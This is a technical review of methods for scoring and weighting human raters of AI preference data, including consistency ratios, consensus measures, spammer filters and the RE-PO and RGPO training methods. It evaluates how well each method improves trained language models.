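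Even 11.3 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed half of the raters at random. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority the other way about one time in four. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts, so some verdicts would reverse however the researchers chose which raters to remove.

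### Screening by personal traits

If consistent raters shared some recognisable trait, a developer could recruit them without repeating any items. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such a trait among 97 of the PluriHarms raters, testing age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and psychological profile, among other characteristics. None had a statistically significant effect on the inconsistency ratio. Stable differences between raters accounted for about 11 percent of the variation that their statistical model left unexplained, compared with about 51 percent for differences between themes.

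Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about screening. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they recommend screening raters by rationality and giving more weight to reliable ones. They gave ten people a 20-question test of rational thinking, then had them judge twice whether GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions were correct. Those who did well on the test gave the same judgement both times in 92 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for those who did badly. They also disagreed with an expert's labels less often, 8 percent of the time compared with 34 percent.

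Ten people are too few to support a general hiring rule. The 45 percent figure is odd, because someone who flipped a coin between "correct" and "incorrect" would keep about 50 percent of their judgements. A single doctoral student supplied all the expert labels.

The two findings are compatible, however. Alsagheer and colleagues tested people's reasoning and then gave them more reasoning questions, so their screening test was close to a set of gold questions. They accept that subjective questions can have several valid answers. Ghafouri and colleagues used background traits to predict variation in judgements of harm. Their result gives developers no reason to screen by demographics, but given the problems with their ratio, some traits may still predict repeat agreement.

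Traits are also a poor guide to what people think. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9 percent with combinations of traits included. They point out that most of the variance comes from differences between the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, a developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women, or of liberals and conservatives, can't assume that the group represents the full range of opinion.

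### Random answers represent nobody's values

Supporters of filtering reasonably reply to the pluralists that a rater who clicks at random isn't expressing a minority view, and that keeping that rater's labels doesn't make a dataset more representative. Kraus and Kroll criticise researchers who would keep every label on subjective tasks, because some of the disagreement always comes from mistakes and inattention.

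Random answers can make a minority appear where none exists. If 100 people all hold the same view on a yes-or-no question but 25 of them click at random, about 12 or 13 will appear to dissent. Random answers also distort the size of real minorities. If 20 percent of people hold a view and a quarter of all raters answer at random, the view will appear to have about 27.5 percent support. Pluralists therefore also need some way to remove random answers.

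Raters who don't do the task properly, or spammers, are difficult to identify. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filtering methods on two datasets in which other researchers had already identified the spammers. One was a set of safety ratings with 19 spammers among 123 raters, and the other was an opinion survey of online workers with 40 among 207. All three methods rely to some extent on agreement between raters.

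On the survey, no method classified people more accurately at any cut-off than a rule that removed nobody, which means that at least half of the people each method removed were genuine. The methods did somewhat better on the safety ratings, but only when they removed the lowest-scoring few percent. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters on the basis of their labels alone, even though 15 percent of raters in one dataset and 19 percent in the other were spammers. Removing more than 5 percent moved the average label away from the average among genuine raters.

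The methods failed partly because their designers had assumed spammers would answer more randomly than they did. Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many other people, so they pass a filter based on agreement, which penalises careful dissenters.

The CWS ratio helps here because it identifies raters who give every item the same score but doesn't penalise dissenters with stable views. However, a rater who sincerely considers every item harmless would also fail. A developer can reduce this risk by including a few items that almost everyone would call harmful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest such unambiguous test questions, along with evidence other than the labels, such as how long a rater spent on the task.

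*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a compromise. Like Dawid-Skene, it estimates raters' reliability and the true labels together, but it allows each group of raters to have its own true label for an item. A rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore keep a high reliability score, while one who disagrees with both looks like a spammer.

NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, 20 percent of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one true label for everyone. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority because, with five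 raters per item, about a third of items have no minority rater.

The simulation suits NUTMEG because everyone in a group who answers carefully gives the same answer. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and NUTMEG would treat a dissenter within a group much as older methods treat a dissenting group. Li and colleagues' results suggest that grouping raters by demographics would miss most differences of opinion about harm. Ivey and colleagues note that developers could instead infer the groups from raters' answers, but would then have to decide how many people must share an unusual view to count as a group.

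## Are discriminating, consistent raters more often right?

A developer who selects raters by their CWS ratio assumes that they will usually be more accurate than the raters below the cut-off, though Weiss and Shanteau never claimed that a high ratio proves a judge right. Researchers can test this assumption on tasks with known answers, as Weiss and colleagues did in 2009 with mental arithmetic and golf.

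### The arithmetic and golf experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students in Los Angeles added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. The researchers encouraged people who considered themselves poor at maths to take part, because a score can only distinguish people who differ in ability. Each problem stayed on the screen for three to five seconds, and students earned five cents for every answer within 5 percent of the right one. They worked through six sets of 64 problems twice, because the CWS ratio requires repeated answers.

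In the second experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a taped cross from nine spots between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. Each golfer took two sets of 21 putts. The researchers calculated the CWS ratio only from how far each ball travelled, not from the direction of the putt or the distance to the cross.

Weiss and colleagues measured accuracy as a person's average distance from the right answer, or from the cross. They also scored consensus by how close each person came to the group's average. They ranked people by each score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

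| Task | People | CWS ratio and accuracy | Consensus and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 20 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Golf putting | 12 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these figures imply that a developer who hired whichever of two randomly chosen people had the higher CWS ratio would get the more accurate one about 66 percent of the time in arithmetic and 74 percent in golf. Hiring by consensus score would raise this to about 75 and 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

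The samples are small, so the 95 percent ranges are wide, from about 0.02 to 0.75 for the arithmetic correlation and from about 0.17 to 0.90 for golf. The ratio probably tracks accuracy on these tasks, but the experiments don't show how closely. Consensus did better both times, though the gap in arithmetic could easily be due to chance.

The participants also knew nothing about the CWS ratio and were trying to be accurate. Raters who know that their pay depends on repeating their earlier ratings might behave differently.

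### Why consensus did better

The students were all estimating the same number, so their high and low guesses partly cancelled out in the average, and a guess's distance from the average was a good substitute for its distance from the true number.

Consensus can also reveal a constant bias, which the CWS ratio can't. Suppose a golfer hits every putt 20 centimetres too far, so the ball travels 140, 160 and 170 centimetres from spots 120, 140 and 150 centimetres away. This golfer discriminates between the distances and repeats each putt perfectly, so the CWS ratio is infinite, but every putt misses. If the other golfers' average is about right, this golfer's consensus score will include the 20-centimetre error.

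In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) provide stronger evidence for consensus. They asked 70 students to put lists in order, such as American presidents by date or countries by area. For two of the eight lists, the students predicted the final order of 32 American football teams and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*.

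Their model assumes that each item has a position on a line, the same for everyone, and that each person perceives these positions with some random error before sorting the items. It estimates the positions and the size of each person's error together, without using the right answers. Someone whose list differs a lot from the order that best fits the group gets a large estimated error, and so a low expertise score.

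Estimated expertise correlated strongly with accuracy on most of the lists, and much more strongly than the students' own confidence did.

| List | Estimated expertise and accuracy | Confidence after the task and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Holidays | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Countries by area | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| US cities | 0.78 | 0.28 |
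| Football teams | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| World cities | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| *Survivor* contestants | 0.40 | −0.09 |

The *Survivor* result is weak, probably because the students had little expertise. All but one gave themselves the lowest possible rating. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result for world cities, because the students also found countries by area hard. They may have shared some wrong ideas about which cities are largest.

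This is evidence for scoring raters by agreement, not for the CWS ratio, because each student sorted each list only once. Lee and colleagues describe tests of discrimination and consistency as depending on known answers, but the golf calculation shows that they don't. They acknowledge that their method is unlikely to work if most people hold the same false belief or if several answers are justified.

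### The result changes if only the order matters

Weiss and colleagues also used a measure of accuracy closer to what preference labelling requires, the correlation between each student's answers and the right answers. This measure ignores some systematic errors. A student whose answers are all 20 percent too low still gets a perfect correlation, because the answers rise and fall in proportion to the right ones.

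By this measure, the CWS ratio's ranking of the students had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.50 for consensus, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to consensus, because the consensus score was based on distance from the group average, which penalised students for the errors that this measure of accuracy ignores.

Developers comparing two responses can often ignore a rater's harshness, since it lowers both scores equally. Raters differ a lot in harshness. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the two extremes ranged from 10 to 81 percent. A consensus score based on how far a rater's scores are from other raters' scores would mark down the harshest and most generous raters even if everyone preferred the same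 responses.

### Consistency sets a ceiling on accuracy

The link between the CWS ratio and this kind of accuracy is partly mathematical. We can divide a rater's scores into a stable part, which stays the same when an item comes up again, and random error. Only the stable part can be related to quality. If V is the variance of the stable part between items, N is the variance of the random error and *r* is the number of times the rater scores each item, the expected CWS ratio is about 1 + rV/N. Rearranging this gives the stable share of the variance in single scores:

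Stable share = V / (V + N) = (CWS − 1) / (CWS − 1 + r)

The correlation between the rater's scores and the truth can be at most the square root of this share. One of the best students had a CWS ratio of 22.6 on one set of additions. With two answers per problem, the stable share is 21.6 / 23.6, or 0.92, so the maximum correlation is 0.96. The student's actual correlation with the right answers was also 0.96, and on four of the other five sets it was within 0.01 of the maximum. This student was judging the right thing, and nearly all the errors that affected the correlation were random.

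The ratio gives only the maximum correlation that a rater's scores could have with quality. For a rater who scores by length and has a ratio of 155, that maximum is 0.99, but the actual correlation could be anywhere between −0.99 and 0.99.

There is a similar ceiling for choices between two responses. Suppose a rater picks the better response with probability *p*, and the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first. The rater gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we call this repeat agreement R and solve for *p*, we get:

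Highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

If every pair had a right answer, the overall repeat agreement of 68 percent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that raters were accurate at most 80 percent of the time. The maximum would be about 85 percent for choices that people first labelled "much better", where repeat agreement was 73.9 percent, and about 71 percent for "slightly better", where it was 58.6 percent. If some pairs are harder than others, accuracy must be below these maximums for the same repeat agreement.

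Reversing all of a rater's answers would leave their consistency unchanged, so repeat agreement of 68 percent is also compatible with an accuracy of only 20 percent. A low consistency score therefore rules out high accuracy, while a high score only makes it possible.

Research on experts suggests that random error often accounts for much of their inaccuracy. Larrick and Feiler describe studies in which researchers built a statistical model of one expert's past judgements and used it to predict new cases. These models can outperform the expert because they apply the same knowledge without the random error. But the expert must have some knowledge to copy, and Larrick and Feiler argue that people develop it only when the task is predictable and they get quick, accurate feedback. A preference rater who never learns which labels were mistaken may become more consistent in making the same mistakes.

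### Do recognised experts have higher ratios?

Most of the other evidence for the CWS ratio compares groups of people instead of checking their answers. In addition to the auditors and livestock judges in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, there are two studies in Weiss and Shanteau's original paper, *Empirical assessment of expertise*, in which the ratio distinguished experts from non-experts. Weiss and colleagues cite later work in which ergonomists had higher ratios than other professionals when judging patients' risk of arm and hand disorders.

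These results don't show that the people with higher ratios were right, because repeatable judgements can still be wrong. In a thesis on pig judging, Vitlo compared judges' assessments of live pigs with the quality of the carcasses. The judges' estimates were mostly repeatable, with an average repeatability of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their rankings of the live pigs had no significant correlation with the ranking of the carcasses.

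Pauley and colleagues' studies of pilots show how the testing procedure can affect the result. In their first study, the CWS ratio failed to separate pilots from geography students, and they found no relationship between the ratio and flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the weather scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, so a test of consistency alone would have wrongly ranked the students first.

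In the second study, the researchers tested only qualified pilots and added a task to stop them relying on their memory of earlier answers. The pilots' CWS ratios were related to their flight experience. The researchers concluded that the new procedure was a more valid measure of expertise.

Memory can distort the ratio a great deal. Suppose a rater has a true ratio of 5 on items scored twice, but remembers the first score for half of the items and repeats it. Those items add nothing to the measured inconsistency, so the measured ratio rises to about 11. If raters differ in how much they remember, the ratio will partly rank them by memory.

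The second study doesn't prove that memory caused the earlier failure, because the researchers changed the participants as well as the procedure. Flight experience is also only a proxy for accuracy.

### Raters drawn to length or tone

The most useful finding for preference labelling comes from *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, where irrelevant attributes of job candidates were more informative about expertise than relevant ones. One possible explanation is that both experts and novices know a candidate's work history matters, but novices find it harder to ignore details that don't. Raters of AI answers may be similar. Most will mark down an obviously wrong answer, but they may differ more in how much a confident tone or extra length sways them.

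A developer can test this by calculating separate ratios for relevant and irrelevant features. Suppose two raters score four versions of the same answer twice:

| Version | Rater E's scores | Rater F's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 70, 74 | 30, 34 |
| Correct, padded | 76, 72 | 76, 72 |
| Wrong, short | 32, 28 | 32, 28 |
| Wrong, padded | 30, 34 | 70, 74 |

Raters E and F both have a CWS ratio of 147. But Rater E gives correct versions an average of 73 and wrong ones 31, while padding adds only 2 points. To calculate discrimination for one feature, we square half the gap between the two averages and multiply by eight, the number of scores. This gives 8 × 21² = 3,528 for correctness and 8 × 1² = 8 for padding. Dividing by inconsistency, which is 8 for both raters, gives Rater E a ratio of 441 for correctness and 1, the chance level, for padding. Rater F's ratio is 1 for correctness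 and 441 for padding.

The developer has to write the versions carefully. Extra length is irrelevant only if it adds nothing, and some users would consider a warm tone part of a good answer.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) shows that a preference for length can affect a whole group. People rated the written explanations that accompanied forecasts. An explanation's average rating correlated at 0.62 with its length (measured as the square root of its word count), but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

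Luck explains part of the weak link, because a well-reasoned forecast can still turn out wrong. Averaged over each forecaster's whole record, ratings and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.40. But averaging did not remove the raters' preference for length. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so averaging would have cancelled many of their individual quirks while preserving the habit they shared. Raters who follow such a habit would score well on consensus, and those who follow it consistently would score well on a CWS ratio.

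The same problem arises with AI judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the use of Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability score, as a measure of a judge's capability. Alpha is high when a judge's marks on different questions rise and fall together. If a judge marks polished answers too high on every question, these errors also rise and fall together, which can raise alpha while making the marks less accurate.

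### Evidence from preference labels

No published study appears to calculate CWS ratios for people comparing AI responses and check them against known answers. The closest evidence comes from Alsagheer and colleagues' ten participants. The more consistent group also agreed with the expert more often, at 92 percent, just below the 96 percent ceiling set by its consistency. But the groups were very small, and the questions had right answers.

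Liu and colleagues make a theoretical case for estimating a rater's effort from repeated items rather than expert checks. Over a wide range of test lengths, the largest error a developer should expect from repeats was smaller than the smallest error from expert checks, especially when opinion on a typical item was close to evenly split. On such items, a careful rater will often disagree with the expert but should still agree with their own earlier answer.

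However, this argument is about effort, and a hard-working rater can be wrong. It also assumes that careful raters seldom change their minds, which is doubtful for close comparisons.

A developer could test directly whether consistent raters are more often right by using pairs of mathematical or programming answers that a program can check. Each rater would see every pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and the developer would compare raters' repeat agreement with their accuracy. About 35 raters would give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as large as the 0.46 in the arithmetic experiment. The result might not apply to poems or advice, where raters can reasonably want different things.

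Until someone runs such a test, how reasonable it is to treat consistent raters as accurate depends on the task. It is reasonable when raters' errors are mostly random, when they are judging the quality the developer cares about, and when they aren't swayed by a misleading feature. Checking short calculations probably meets these conditions, since mistakes are mostly slips and a longer sum doesn't look more correct. Comparing two long medical explanations probably doesn't, because raters without medical training may fall back on length and confidence. In that case, a developer would learn more by showing raters a few pairs in which the shorter, plainer answer is known to be right than by showing them the same pairs again.

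## Does selecting or weighting raters improve the trained model?

Researchers have tried several ways of using rater scores in training, and the resulting models usually do a few percentage points better on automated tests. It is much less clear that they improve because the scores identified the good raters, since most of the methods also discount or drop individual labels, which can help regardless of who gave them.

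Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much bad labels harm the trained model. They randomly reversed some of the labels on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a small language model on them with DPO. An AI judge then compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean the reversals did no harm. The win rate was 45.9 percent when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, 41.7 percent when 20 percent were, and 34.5 percent when 30 percent were. A developer whose labels are mostly good can therefore gain only a few percentage points by finding the bad ones.

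### Dropping inattentive users

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) tested the simplest use of a rater score, which is to drop the worst raters. The raters are ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses to their own prompt and click on the one they prefer. The company can't give these users gold questions or repeated items, because the users choose the prompts.

Cai and Li's solution is to take the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability:

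1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random (η = 0) chooses it in about 25. An iterative procedure similar to Dawid-Skene estimates each user's attentiveness.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, dropped the fifth of users with the lowest estimates and trained a model with DPO on the rest. In four tests, this raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 63 to 67 percent, 58 to 64, 67 to 73 and 67 to 68. Dropping a fifth worked best when most users were attentive, and a stricter cut-off worked better when more of them clicked at random. Beyond some point, the harm from losing data outweighed the benefit of dropping more users.

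Another test suggests that the gain came from dropping the right users. When both responses came from the same model, the estimates of users' attentiveness contained no information, so the filter removed a fifth of the users roughly at random. The win rate stayed at 59 percent, whereas filtering by users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67 percent.

But simulated users are easier to sort than real ones. All the careful choices came from a single reward model and the rest were random, so no two attentive users ever disagreed about a pair. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive and lose their influence.

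### RE-PO: estimating whether each label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep all the raters and use the model being trained to assess each label. As in Crowd-BT, every rater has a reliability, η, which is the probability that one of their labels is correct. The current model gives the recorded preference a probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is then:

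w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives a recorded preference a probability of only 0.2. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, *w* is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, *w* is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27. The method uses *w* to divide the training loss between the recorded preference and its opposite:

Loss = −[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

Setting *w* to 1 gives ordinary DPO, where a label pushes the model towards the recorded preference with a strength proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.8 in this example. In RE-PO the strength is proportional to w − p, which is 0.49 for the reliable rater and 0.07 for the other rater.

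The rater's new reliability is the average of *w* over all their labels. If the *w* values for a rater's ten labels add up to 8.1, the rater's reliability becomes 0.81. In practice, training uses small batches of labels, and after each batch the reliability moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's average.

RE-PO gives raters higher scores when they agree with the model they are helping to train. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the starting model ranks responses poorly. Even with a good starting model, a careful rater who objects to one of its recurring faults could be given less weight.

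When RE-PO estimates that a label is probably wrong, the estimate is sometimes justified. One UltraFeedback prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as better gave the right number, 13, but then invented and answered a long series of other questions. The rejected response gave 13 and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

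Cao and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. An AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 to produce a win rate, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. RE-PO's largest gain in length-controlled win rate was from 28.5 to 35.5 percent, for Mistral-7B trained with DPO. For Llama-3-8B trained with IPO, a variant of DPO, RE-PO raised the uncorrected win rate from 41.6 to 48.6 percent.

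These gains must come from discounting particular labels, so they are not evidence for scoring raters. The datasets didn't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one rater. A single reliability value can't separate good raters from bad ones.

The seven-point gain over DPO also looks like a favourable result, because it came from the best of eight combinations of starting reliability and update speed that Cao and colleagues tried with Mistral-7B. That combination gave 35.5 percent. The other seven gave between 30.1 and 33.4 percent, which is 1.6 to 4.9 points better than DPO.

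### A test with 227 real raters

The more relevant test of RE-PO used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them subject experts. Each comparison has four labels, and the dataset records who gave each one, so RE-PO could estimate each rater's reliability separately. Cao and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

| Starting model | AI judge | DPO | RE-PO | Gain |
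|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 28.8% | 31.8% | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek | 30.2% | 32.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 36.7% | 41.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek | 36.3% | 40.4% | 4.1 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They are some of the best evidence that rater weights help when the raters are real people, and the gains don't depend on one judge. But Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO here. To test whether the individual reliabilities mattered, they would need to run RE-PO on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all raters. If that version did equally well, scoring raters individually would have added nothing.

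### RGPO: weighting by agreement between reliable raters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, score the raters before training begins. Their method is called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It runs Dawid-Skene with three possible answers (A is better, a tie, B is better), which gives an estimated true label for each comparison and a confusion matrix for each rater. The rater's score is the average of three probabilities from that matrix:

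q = [P(says A if A is better) + P(says tie if tied) + P(says B if B is better)] / 3

This formula penalises raters who never declare a tie. They get zero for the middle term, so their score can't exceed 0.67 even if they always identify the better response. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646.

RGPO then gives each comparison a weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agree. It sets aside the tie votes and calculates what share of the remaining raters' combined scores supports each response. If these shares are P_A and P_B, the disagreement is their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

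H = −P_A × log₂ P_A − P_B × log₂ P_B

H is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The weight and the loss are:

Weight = (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1) / 2

Loss = −weight × log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0 and 1 into about 0.76, and λ is a setting that is normally 1. The second formula is the usual DPO loss, multiplied by the weight. These are the weights for some possible votes by four raters:

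| Votes | Rater scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | Any | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.8 for the majority, 0.5 for the dissenter | 0.66 |
| 3 to 1 | All equal | 0.59 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.5 for the majority, 0.8 for the dissenter | 0.53 |
| 2 to 2 | All equal | 0.50 |

Under this weighting, an evenly split comparison still has 57 percent of the influence of a unanimous one, and agreement among four poor raters counts as much as agreement among four good ones. Stronger weighting did worse. When Huang and colleagues used 1 − H itself as the weight, which gives evenly split comparisons no influence, the length-controlled win rate was 35.5 percent, the same as for ordinary DPO.

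### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, a predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, from which they used 11,824 comparisons. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. These are the results with DPO:

| Dataset | Starting model | Arena-Hard: DPO | With RGPO | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | With RGPO |
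|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 43.7% | 46.6% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 77.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 36.7% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 76.9% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

They also added RGPO to IPO and to SimPO, another variant of DPO. RGPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 result in all 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and training method, and the Arena-Hard result in ten of them. RGPO seems to help, though usually by only a few points.

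The largest gain, from RGPO, is misleading because the model still ended up worse than before training. Llama-3-8B scored 36.9 percent on Arena-Hard before training, 6.1 percent after training with SimPO on HelpSteer2, and 26.1 percent when RGPO was added.

The gain of 2.9 points for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, about 15 prompts out of 500, is probably an overestimate too. Huang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but they list only one random seed, so the result may come from a single training run. All six values of λ they tried beat DPO, by an average of 1.6 points, and the default of 1 did best. The results don't follow a pattern (values of 1, 1.5 and 2 gave 46.6, 44.3 and 46.2 percent), so differences of a point or two are probably chance.

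### Where the gain comes from

Huang and colleagues removed each part of RGPO in turn, again with Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref.

| Version | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Both (RGPO) | 46.6% | 38.3% |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the ordinary vote with Dawid-Skene's estimated labels. The agreement weights did little or nothing without those labels.

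But the new labels also change which comparisons the model trains on. RGPO classifies 29 percent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12 percent under the ordinary vote. Both versions drop ties before training, so the training set shrinks from about 9,200 comparisons to 7,400. Part of the gain may come from removing close pairs, which a developer could identify from the votes without scoring any raters. Huang and colleagues also report faster training, which they credit to the cleaner labels and the weighting, but training time and the number of comparisons both fell by 19 percent.

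Huang and colleagues did test one simpler filter. They removed the labels that MultiPref's raters had marked "not-confident" or "random-guess", then trained with ordinary DPO. The resulting model scored 45.2 percent on Arena-Hard. Its gain was about half of RGPO's, although the filter removed only 4 percent of the labels. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, starting with those where the vote was closest.

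The HelpSteer2 results are a further reason to doubt that the gain depends on knowing the raters. That dataset doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every item as coming from one "rater", the second from another, and so on up to six. Labels in the first three positions tend to be more generous, and the positions' scores range from 0.48 to 0.70, but there is no evidence that the same person filled the same position each time. If RGPO helps even when its "raters" aren't individual people, it may be mostly correcting for disagreement about particular items.

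Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores among MultiPref's real raters, those below 0.4, came mainly from people who had labelled very few items. Using these scores as weights does little harm, because these raters affect few comparisons. But a developer who used them to dismiss raters would mostly dismiss newcomers.

### Weighting comparisons instead of raters

Luo and colleagues weight each comparison separately. They argue that a method which assumes one overall error rate treats every comparison alike, so it can't identify the wrong ones. Weighting raters has the same problem within one person's work, because a rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets the same weight for the one wrong label in ten as for the nine correct ones. Weighting comparisons also works when each one has a single label and nobody recorded who gave it.

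Luo and colleagues use the same formula as Crowd-BT and RE-PO, except that a weight for each comparison, *w*, replaces the rater's reliability. The method accepts the label when *w* is 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. Because each label has its own weight, the method could ignore or reverse every label that the model contradicts. To prevent this, they add a penalty that keeps *w* at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong.

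They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose we know the true quality gap between two responses, *d*, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone reversed the label. If we judge from that one label whether it was reversed, we will be wrong at least 1 / (1 + e^d) of the time, which is 27 percent when the gap is 1 and 5 percent when it is 3. Methods like this can therefore catch mistakes on easy pairs but not on close ones.

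In the experiment with reversed labels, the new method won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 percent of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels when 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels were reversed. It also won 52.8 percent when none were reversed, so part of its advantage does not come from finding the reversed labels.

Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had reversed, so they could check which of them the method found. The method reduced the weight of only about 30 percent of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels whose weight it reduced had not been reversed. A rival method, PLC-DPO, was no better than chance at directing its corrections to the reversed labels, yet its average win rate was almost the same (54.0 percent compared with 54.1). A better model is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the bad labels, so the gains from RE-PO and RGPO don't prove that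 their rater scores are accurate.

Random reversals are also easier to handle than shared biases. Luo and colleagues ran simulations, without a language model, in which the reversals were either random or linked to a feature unrelated to the true preference, as would happen if raters made mistakes because they liked long answers. Their method reduced DPO's error by 40 percent when the reversals were random and by 21 percent when they were linked to the feature.

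### What AI judges can miss

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure an AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. Replacing one judge with another, as Cao and colleagues did, guards against preferences peculiar to one model but not against those that AI judges share.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how far an AI judge's preferences can differ from people's. In that study, 87 people compared two answers to their own past prompts, one of which used personal information about them. GPT-5.2 predicted their choices correctly 58 percent of the time, barely better than the 55 percent from always choosing the answer without personal information. When it was given each pair in both orders, it chose the personalised answer 67 percent of the time, while the people chose it only 45 percent of the time. Training a model on this judge's preferences would have made its answers more personalised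 than its users wanted. Personalisation may be unusually hard to judge, but nobody has shown that the gains from RE-PO or RGPO would hold if people compared the answers.

An average win rate also doesn't show who benefits. RGPO relies on Dawid-Skene, which assumes that each comparison has a single true label, so the resulting model could suit the majority better and the minority worse and still do better on both benchmarks.

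### Nobody has tested repeat agreement

RE-PO, RGPO and Luo and colleagues' method measure whether a label agrees with other raters or with the model, not whether the rater would give the same answer twice. A rater with a high CWS ratio and unusual views could therefore get a low weight from any of them.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to select raters by their own consistency, train a language model on their labels and compare it with a model trained without that selection. Liu and colleagues make a theoretical case for scoring raters on repeated items, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving unstable answers less weight, but neither group reports training a model to test its advice.

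*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to testing this, but it selected a type of label rather than a group of raters. It trained a reward model on only the 291 clear ("much better") preferences, which were more repeatable, although only ten of the 87 participants repeated any judgements. The model predicted the clear preferences of people who weren't in its training data 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for an AI judge that used the same kind of criteria. The paper doesn't report results for a reward model trained on all the labels. Strong preferences are also likely to be easier to predict, whoever holds them.

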